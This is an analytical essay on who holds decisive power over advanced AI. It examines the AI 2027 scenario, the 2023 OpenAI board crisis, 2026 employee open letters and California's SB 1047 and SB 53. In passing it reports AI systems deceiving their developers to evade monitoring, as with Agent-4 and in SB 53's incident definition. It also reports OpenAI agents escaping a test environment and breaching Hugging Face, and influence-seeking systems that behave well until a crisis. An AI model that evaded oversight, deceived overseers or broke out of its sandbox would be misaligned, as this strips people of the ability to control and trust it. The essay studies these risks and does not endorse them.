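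According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year if the risk were constant. Plan A replaces the single vote in *AI 2027*, which becomes irreversible in about two months, with a choice that governments have to keep making for eleven years. This gives legislatures, courts and voters many more chances to intervene, for better or worse.

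The last step would be the hardest to undo. Around 2040, once the two governments are very sure that their AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders still run ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup. In the United States, this change would probably take a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 state legislatures could block it.

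## Why scenario writers centre a few insiders

Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave the central decision in *AI 2027* to ten people. If they did so because they expect a small group to decide, the scenario is evidence for that view, though only as good as their judgement. But the small cast could also be explained by their working methods, the needs of a readable story, the readers they hoped to reach, or their own careers. Any of these would make the scenario weaker evidence of who will decide.

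### A best guess, with thin politics

The journalist Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, asked Kokotajlo how a scenario differs from science fiction. He replied that AI 2027 was his best guess at what would happen, while most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point. Five people worked on it full-time for more than half a year. He doesn't expect events to follow its exact sequence, because every detail added to a story makes it less probable.

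One change to the plot suggests that Kokotajlo means it. He recalls that in an early draft, SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier models, became law. The real bill failed, and the team rewrote the story so that there was no meaningful regulation. Writers determined to have insiders decide everything would probably not have included the law. But the change also shows that the story could easily have given other people a say in the decisions.

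Kokotajlo told Sun that the team asked think-tank staff, congressional aides and other policy people what to expect politically, found that nobody knew, and used its best guess. Sun praises his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, for anticipating confusing reports of deceptive AI and tools that build a website from a sentence. Those successes are weak evidence that he can predict what a court or legislature will do.

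### Asking what happens next

According to *AI 2027*, its team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again, without aiming for any particular conclusion.

Always choosing the likeliest next step is a good way to avoid working backwards from a moral, but it can leave out events that are unlikely in any given month and likely over a longer period. Suppose that in each of the eight months from April to November 2027 there is a 15 per cent chance that a court, a legislature or a staff revolt seriously interrupts OpenBrain. No interruption is the likeliest outcome every month, so the writer never includes one. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73 per cent. The 15 per cent is only an illustration, and at 3 per cent a month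 the total would be about 22 per cent. Executives stay in the story because they have something to decide every month.

Role-play can correct some of this, since players do things that a careful forecaster wouldn't have picked. When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to run war games. In one, the players had their AI systems design working lie detectors. American and Chinese leaders could then face daily questions about whether anyone was cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The president also used the lie detectors to test people's loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo calls this perhaps his favourite example of something the team hadn't considered. Even so, the surprise mostly involved presidents and their staff.

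About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario, and the team has run more than 30 in all, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Each takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The project lists the players' jobs but not their roles in the game, so the list doesn't establish that most of the roles are executives and officials.

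The game's format probably favours insiders anyway. One player can easily play a president or a chief executive, but would find it much harder to play an electorate. The game also opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen it. The team chose that date partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely any earlier, so legislatures have already missed their best chance to intervene when play begins. If the players follow the scenario's dates to December, they have half an hour for each month, and a court might not rule on a lawsuit filed in the first turn before the game ends.

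The exercises can't fully explain the choice of characters, though. Kokotajlo says the team considered turning one of the exercises into the scenario, but instead wrote its own story and used them for inspiration.

### A story with a powerful reader

Scott Alexander rewrote the draft of AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging. The AI Futures Project credits him with "the fun parts of the text" and the other writers with the boring parts. Kokotajlo says the events themselves were still the team's best guess.

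A story with two endings needs an event that decides between them, and a vote is convenient. It happens on one day, readers can follow it in a paragraph, and a couple of changed votes produce the other ending. A typical lawsuit has months of filings, then an appeal or a settlement with no clear winner. The convenience of a vote may well explain why the scenario has a single branch point, but not why a company committee controls it, since a 5–4 Supreme Court ruling would be just as easy to tell.

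The AI Futures Project denies that it writes mainly for people in power. When a blog reader asked who the intended audience was, it answered that its top priority was being correct, its second was explaining its ideas to a wide audience, and reaching specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority". Another reader found this ranking odd, given that the team thought there might be so little time left.

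AI 2027 reached at least one powerful reader, Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later he released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, in which he asked Vance about Kokotajlo's predictions of doom. Vance replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name AI 2027, but he almost certainly meant it, and Axios has since reported that Vance read it.

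Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said that the government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

Vance read AI 2027, and he might one day have a say in a decision like the one it describes. That is weak evidence that Kokotajlo's team chose its characters to attract him, because as a former senator he might also have been interested in a scenario about Congress.

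### The writers' own world

The team's careers are a more plausible influence. Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, where writing an unpublished scenario gave him the idea that companies that fall behind in the race will start asking for regulation. OpenBrain's rivals do this in AI 2027. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips; and Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI safety advocacy group and has worked on policy in Washington. None of their biographies mentions a legal career or research on how legislatures behave.

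AI 2027 drew comments on its December 2024 draft from more than 100 people, including some from Congress and Washington think tanks. But when Sun asked who else should write scenarios, especially where the team had gaps in its knowledge, Kokotajlo answered "mostly people at AI companies". He thinks many of them expect something like AI 2027 and are too busy building it to write about it. They would know a great deal about what a laboratory might do next, but a trial lawyer or a state legislator would probably see other ways the scenario could unfold.

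### Scenarios without a deciding vote

Other researchers have described AI catastrophes in which no small group is in charge. One example is *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano published in 2019 while working at OpenAI. In the first half, companies, governments and individuals use machine learning to pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what they want, such as less crime. As the systems get better at this, people gradually lose the ability to steer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and behave well while it suits them. Then many of them fail together during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. This outcome results from many separate decisions to adopt useful systems, and reversing any one decision would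 make almost no difference.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need fades. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to voters, and companies that grow rich from AI can influence both politics and culture. Humans could permanently lose control this way without a coup or any plotting by AI systems. Businesses, consumers and states would all contribute, and no single decision would determine the outcome.

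These two works make it hard to attribute the focus on insiders to the writers' careers alone, since Christiano wrote his while working at a leading laboratory and David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had worked at Anthropic. A bigger difference from AI 2027 is speed. Both works describe a slow loss of control, which gives courts, legislatures and voters plenty of time to act. A slower story therefore gives outsiders a larger part, although they may still fail.

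Neither work has a dated plot, however, so format could also explain the difference. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has both dates and alternative endings. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The concentrated control that AI 2027 predicts is therefore only one of the possibilities.

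In the scenario "Plateau", progress has stalled by early 2027, and the company FrontierAI bets on a training run that uses five times the computing power of any public model. In one branch, the run fails, investors retreat, and cheap, modest AI spreads through everyday life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival, OmniAI, soon releases a similar model with safeguards against misuse for anyone to download. By December a research collective has broken the safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

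This branch point depends on a fact about the technology, not on anyone's decision. But in the second ending, the insiders who lead OmniAI choose to release the model. After that, nobody can recall the copies, and the laws that the American, European and Chinese governments pass in 2028 come too late. The release is more clearly irreversible than the committee's vote in AI 2027, but whether it was pivotal depends on whether another company would soon have released something similar.

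The think tank CFG also chose its plots more formally. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up its own development and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. It then thinned out and grouped the 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. It dropped public backlash, which it defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and treated it as a cause of other things, such as a treaty. Leaving it out avoids counting the same influence twice, but also means that public opinion matters only when governments act on it.

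CFG wrote openly for policymakers, which also affected its choices. It left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy and CFG wanted a manageable number of scenarios. An intended audience can therefore narrow a set of scenarios even when the writers are careful and explain their choices.

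The expectation of fast, secret progress seems to be the main reason for AI 2027's tiny cast. Writing month by month probably made the cast smaller still. The evidence that the writers tailored it to powerful readers is much weaker.

### What the stories leave out

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, criticises narratives about superintelligence in general, without singling out AI 2027. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that these narratives treat superintelligence as inevitable, so people debate how to align it when they should be asking which AI systems they want and who should build them. They say this focus looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes human extinction, but it avoids "legitimate democratic questions" about power and rights.

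Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that researchers pay more attention to short chains of events because these are easier to model. In their example of a longer chain, human rights violations weaken democracy, which makes countries worse at coordinating and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. They concede that establishing how common this bias is would take empirical research. Scenario writers could plausibly share it, since a committee switching off an AI in one step is easier to model than the many steps through which a weakened legislature affects the outcome.

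Kokotajlo argues in his defence that predicting something isn't the same as wanting it. He told Sun that he would feel silly warning everyone about a cliff ahead while asking them not to mention it in case the bus driver sped up. He also said the team was working on a new branch of the scenario to show what it thought should happen, rather than what it expected.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the team wants ten people to decide, since AI 2027 presents that as a danger, but it is weaker against Müller and Spielkamp, who worry about what the discussion leaves out. AI 2040 partly meets their objection by making the arrival of superintelligence a political choice, although two governments make most of that choice. The remaining disagreement is largely about time, because Müller and Spielkamp want parliaments, workplaces and communities to determine the future of AI, and on AI 2027's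 schedule those institutions would have only months to do so.

### Could a scenario strengthen its own cast?

One reader told the AI Futures Project that scenarios "instantiate authority", because each one implies who may decide and who can overrule them. If donors and campaigners believe that ten people will decide, they may put all their effort into influencing those ten. Courts and legislatures would then get less help and expertise, and might become as irrelevant as the scenario predicted.

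Kokotajlo has a similar worry about companies, that they will use AI 2027 to raise money from investors and cite China to justify cutting corners on safety. He thinks they would find other excuses if the scenario didn't exist, but he admits the problem keeps him up at night a bit.

There is little evidence either way. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, uses Vance's answer to argue that AI 2027 failed to make officials take a pause seriously. But American officials were worried about losing to China long before 2025, so Vance might have said the same thing without reading the scenario. He also didn't rule out a pause. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario, reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when one of its creators pushed back the forecast. That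 suggests officials were paying attention, but not that anyone gained or lost power as a result.

A scenario that gives lawmakers little influence might even get them more involved in AI policy. Congress achieves almost nothing in AI 2027, yet the scenario's fame probably helped Kokotajlo get his Senate hearing in September 2026.

An experiment could measure how a scenario's choice of decision-maker affects readers. Researchers could write two versions of a story with the same technology and ending, but have a company committee make the crucial decision in one and a federal court in the other. They would randomly assign each reader one version, then ask them to divide $100 between lobbying AI companies, funding lawsuits and campaigning for new laws. If readers of the committee version gave much more to lobbying companies, and still did so a month later, the choice of decision-maker would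 have changed their view of who matters. Donors and congressional staff would be the most useful people to test, but also the hardest to recruit.

It would be harder to show that a scenario had given the people it features more actual power. The best evidence would be records of officials or funders citing the scenario when they moved a decision or money away from courts and legislatures, along with some reason to think they wouldn't have done so otherwise. Comparing grants from before and after AI 2027 came out in April 2025 would be a start, but AI was changing so quickly that it would be difficult to isolate the effect of one story.

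## Employees: OpenAI in November 2023 and the open letter of July 2026

In *AI 2027*, employees of the fictional company OpenBrain clearly succeed once, when their protests keep the chief executive in his job. Something similar had already happened at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

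### Four signatures

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold its products. Fortune (2023) reported that none of the six directors held a financial stake, and investors had no power at board level. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.

Four directors signed: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at an AI policy think tank. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Although The Piedmont Exedra (2026) gives the result as 4–0, four is the smallest majority of six, so any one of the four could have stopped the dismissal by refusing to sign.

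Much of the evidence about their reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the other three, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had believed her accounts of several incidents without checking them with the other people involved. He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

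The Verge Today (2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board already had its own concerns, which evidence from Sutskever and Murati strengthened. But the four votes were not independent judgements, because one executive had supplied much of the evidence behind them.

### Five days

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with about $13 billion committed. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research.

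By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team of about 770 people would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per person. Most of that would go toward matching employees' pay and the OpenAI shares they expected to receive.

Microsoft and other big investors pressed the board to reinstate Altman. On Sunday the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

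On Monday employees sent the board a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures, and the count eventually reached 745 out of 770, or 97 per cent. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

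His change of heart was not enough to reverse the decision, because the board had four members with Altman and Brockman gone, and a reversal needed three of them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the two sides were still negotiating that night.

They agreed on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo kept his seat, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, and the other three directors left. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. He still ran the company in 2026.

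### Employees or Microsoft?

Microsoft had no formal say over who ran OpenAI. Its investment agreement gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, but GeekWire's account of those rights does not mention the choice of chief executive. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return. In 2023 he said Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

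Nadella did help decide who would oversee Altman afterwards. While negotiating his return, Altman sent Microsoft's executives names for a new board. Text messages released at the trial show Nadella and his colleagues turning down Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. GeekWire reports that Nadella admitted objecting to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his advice.

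Other investors also wanted Altman back. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was planning to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the sale was in jeopardy if he stayed away, so many of the employees who signed stood to gain a lot of money from his return. Toner later said many also feared retaliation if they did not support him. For both reasons, the 745 signatures probably overstate how many people thought the board was wrong.

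The order of events suggests that Microsoft and the investors could not have forced Altman's return alone. They pressed the board all weekend, and it responded by hiring Shear. If only Altman and Brockman had moved to Microsoft, the board would still have had a company full of researchers. Microsoft could perhaps have restricted OpenAI's computing power, but its own customers depended on OpenAI's models. However, many employees had already told Altman that they would resign, so the weekend doesn't clearly show what Microsoft and the investors could have done without them.

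It is unclear whether the employees could have won without Microsoft, but they had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune, 2023), and he extended the offer to staff whose US visas might be at risk. Nadella testified that he worried about employees leaving en masse, and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." A mass exit would have wrecked OpenAI wherever people went, but without a single employer promising to take everyone, signing would have been riskier and fewer employees would probably have signed.

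The employees could therefore probably have forced the board to back down without Microsoft, though more slowly. Microsoft would have been much less likely to succeed without them.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, describes staff who disliked the idea of working at Microsoft and feared they would lose money by moving there. But the directors only had to believe the threat for it to work. Sutskever believed it, and testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

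### When a threat to leave works

Employees have this kind of power when the company cannot easily replace them, when they can leave together and when they have somewhere else to work. OpenAI's staff met all three conditions in November 2023, but any of the three might not hold in another case.

Companies can replace a group of employees more easily as the rest of the workforce grows. The 745 OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in November 2023 were about 97 per cent of its staff, but would have been only about 17 per cent of the roughly 4,500 it had in 2026. Workers whose jobs take less training have even less power. In 2021 and 2022, a contractor called Sama paid people in Nairobi less than $2 an hour to label violent and disturbing material for ChatGPT. They alleged lasting psychological harm, but they could not have halted OpenAI's work by resigning.

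Leaving together is difficult because the first people to go take most of the risk. Suppose an employee has $2 million of shares in a company that will collapse if half the staff leave. If she leaves alone, she gives up the $2 million and changes almost nothing. Once she is confident that half will leave, she can expect her shares to become worthless whether she stays or goes, and another employer may be offering to replace them. Each signature makes the next one easier, which helps explain why the number of signatures rose from 500 to 745 so quickly.

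The same logic can stop a campaign before it starts. Altman's return was popular and would save the share sale, so his supporters soon had a majority. A safety objection may be neither popular nor financially useful to employees. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers are divided over Agent-4, and secrecy keeps the evidence about it from most of their colleagues. A company can also make it expensive to leave. Until this became public in May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it.

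Being able to work elsewhere is less useful when every possible employer is doing what the employee objects to. An engineer who disliked OpenAI's board could work for Altman at Microsoft, but a researcher who thinks all the leading companies are moving too fast has to either join another of them, which may speed up that company, or give up working on frontier models.

Finally, a threat to destroy a company works only on people who want it to survive. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine agreeing in some extreme circumstances, but that these were not among them. The directors were under enormous pressure, but they could still have let the staff leave if they had shared Toner's view and been prepared to act on it.

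Each of the four directors was pivotal to the decision, but they lacked decisive leverage because other people reversed it within days. Most of the 745 signers were neither executives nor directors, so the episode is evidence against the insider premise. But the signers used their power to restore an executive against the wishes of the board that was supposed to oversee him. Whether this made OpenAI less safe depends on whether the directors were right about Altman, which is hard to judge because the memo relied on secondhand information. The episode suggests that employees can't always be relied on to restrain AI companies, because they will sometimes side with a popular chief executive.

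### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that asked for more oversight. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next. The signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines.

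The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not specify the tools, but the chip tracking and data-centre inspections in *AI 2040* would be obvious candidates.

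The open letter's signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this distinction let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act, or disagreed about the dangers. The signers did disagree, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one from Google, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

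OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. OpenAI committed to very little in its endorsement, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work.

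These endorsements were also not clearly concessions to the staff, because the signers included some of the companies' most senior people, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist. The 2026 signers made a request to a government and threatened nothing, whereas OpenAI's employees had told their board what to do and threatened to leave if it refused. Even if all 1,134 people who signed on the first day had worked at OpenAI, they would have been only a quarter of its staff.

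It is hard to identify a decision that the letter changed. A week before it was published, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that this breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. That pause therefore can't be attributed to the letter. On the day of the letter, Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development, but he gave the new capabilities as his reason.

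John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, signed the letter and made a better case for it. He valued it for creating common knowledge, meaning that people share a belief and know that the others share it. Before the letter, a researcher at OpenAI might have privately favoured coordination while assuming that everybody at Google wanted to race. Afterwards, she could see the names of people there who agreed with her. This could make an agreement between companies easier to start, but somebody would still have to negotiate and enforce it.

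The letter also shows that staff at competing companies can organise. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped them. That help matters because OpenAI, for one, has no recognised trade union.

Another 2026 letter made a more direct demand of employers. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen their own restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected.

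It makes sense for employees of different companies to sign together in a case like this, because the Pentagon can turn to Google if only OpenAI's employees object. When employees of both companies object, neither company can replace the other as easily. But executives can still sign the contract unless the signers are willing to stop work or leave.

### If AI can do the work

The automation that worried the *Pacing the Frontier* signers would also weaken their bargaining position, because a company that can do research with AI has less to lose when its researchers resign. A group of Amazon employees raises this concern in AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, accusing the company of "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". They add that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to employ fewer people.

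An engineer's leverage depends on how much the company could do without her. Even if she no longer writes code, she may still choose the experiments, interpret the results and notice when an AI's work is subtly wrong. The share of a company's code that AI writes can therefore overstate how much leverage employees have lost.

Partial automation might make each remaining employee more powerful. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the work of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers, and the company keeps 100 people to direct it. Each is then responsible for 1 per cent of the research instead of 0.1 per cent, so a single resignation disrupts ten times as much. A hundred people can also organise more easily than a thousand.

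This holds only while AI cannot do the remaining tasks. If all 100 people resign and their work is essential, research stops. But if AI can do that work half as well, research may continue at half the speed, and the company can wait for the AI to improve. The last employees' leverage could therefore rise for a while and then fall quickly. The crisis in *AI 2027* comes late in this process. By then the staff may be most valuable for checking Agent-4, and executives who trust Agent-4 might think they can manage without the staff.

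A small staff is also easier to screen and pay off, and has fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a danger has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63 per cent with 100 people and less than 10 per cent with ten.

Automation could sometimes favour the people who oversee executives. If AI could have done most of OpenAI's research in November 2023, the board could have dismissed Altman and kept the company running even if the staff had followed him to Microsoft. But the board would have needed control of the AI systems, which the chief executive's staff normally run.

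## Legislatures and voters: from the SB 1047 veto to the laws of 2026

SB 1047, the California bill that Kokotajlo's team cut from an early draft of *AI 2027*, passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Since then, several states have regulated frontier models, and the US Senate has refused to stop them.

### What SB 1047 would have allowed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

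The strongest clause would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the rules. A first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat could have cost the developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing power for training. That maximum would have been more than $10 million for any model the bill covered.

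The ban also applied to using a model inside the company, except to train or test it, so it could have covered OpenBrain's use of Agent-4 for research. The attorney general could then have asked a judge to stop that research, which the Oversight Committee voted 6–4 to continue. The judge would have had the same inconclusive evidence as the committee. OpenBrain might have escaped the ban through its defence contract, because the bill did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Even so, SB 1047 would have given someone outside the company and the White House a way to stop a model.

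### One official against two chambers

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

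The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members, but it hadn't overridden any governor since 1979. CalMatters (2024) found that nearly all the bills he vetoed that year had passed with more than two-thirds support, and quoted the politics professor Dan Schnur on why legislators still don't override vetoes: "unhappy governors tend to issue more vetoes". SB 1047 was one of the exceptions. Fewer than 50 Assembly members had voted for it, so an override would have required new supporters as well as a willingness to defy the governor.

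Newsom therefore had a real choice, and his decision was clearly pivotal. It is harder to say what would have happened if he had signed, because companies could have challenged the law in court and Congress might have tried harder to override state regulation. But California still has no law that gives its attorney general the power over frontier models that SB 1047 would have given.

### The 99–1 vote

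In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee released its first version of the moratorium on 5 June, tied to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also backed it.

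Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who was trying to save the measure. They agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. But the deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

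That margin exaggerates the opposition. The Daily Caller News Foundation identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could defeat the measure if every Democrat opposed it. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine had already sponsored the amendment, so opponents needed only two more Republicans. Once defeat looked likely, other Republicans had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure.

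Blackburn's change of mind may have been pivotal, although no single vote decided the 99–1 result. If she had kept to the deal, the shorter moratorium might have survived.

The Senate vote is good evidence that insiders can lose, because some of the largest AI companies and the President's advisers wanted the moratorium and failed to get it. However, the vote only left states free to restrict AI models, and governors could still weaken or veto what their legislatures passed.

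### SB 53: a similar target with weaker duties

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Like SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it targets large companies even more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Newsom's objection about smaller models therefore can't explain why he signed one bill and not the other. The bills differ much more in the duties they place on developers than in the models they cover.

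Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to tell the same office about a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

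Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold. The law mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, so the attorney general can't use it to halt a dangerous model.

SB 53 could still have changed the events of *AI 2027*. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If OpenBrain had accepted that Agent-4 was doing this, the state would have known within 15 days, without a leak to the *New York Times*. Safety staff could also have gone to the attorney general with legal protection. But executives who thought the evidence inconclusive could have argued that there was no incident to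 report. Even if they had reported one, the public would have had no right to see the report.

Newsom influenced SB 53 well before he signed it. On the day he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he announced that experts would help the state develop a policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53 cites the report that followed. The AI company Anthropic backed SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

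The final votes on SB 53 were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, so both chambers had enough votes to override a veto. In Tsebelis's terms, the legislature set the agenda but had to choose a bill that the other veto player, the governor, would accept. Newsom had already shown that he would not accept a bill like SB 1047.

### Audits in California, New York and Illinois

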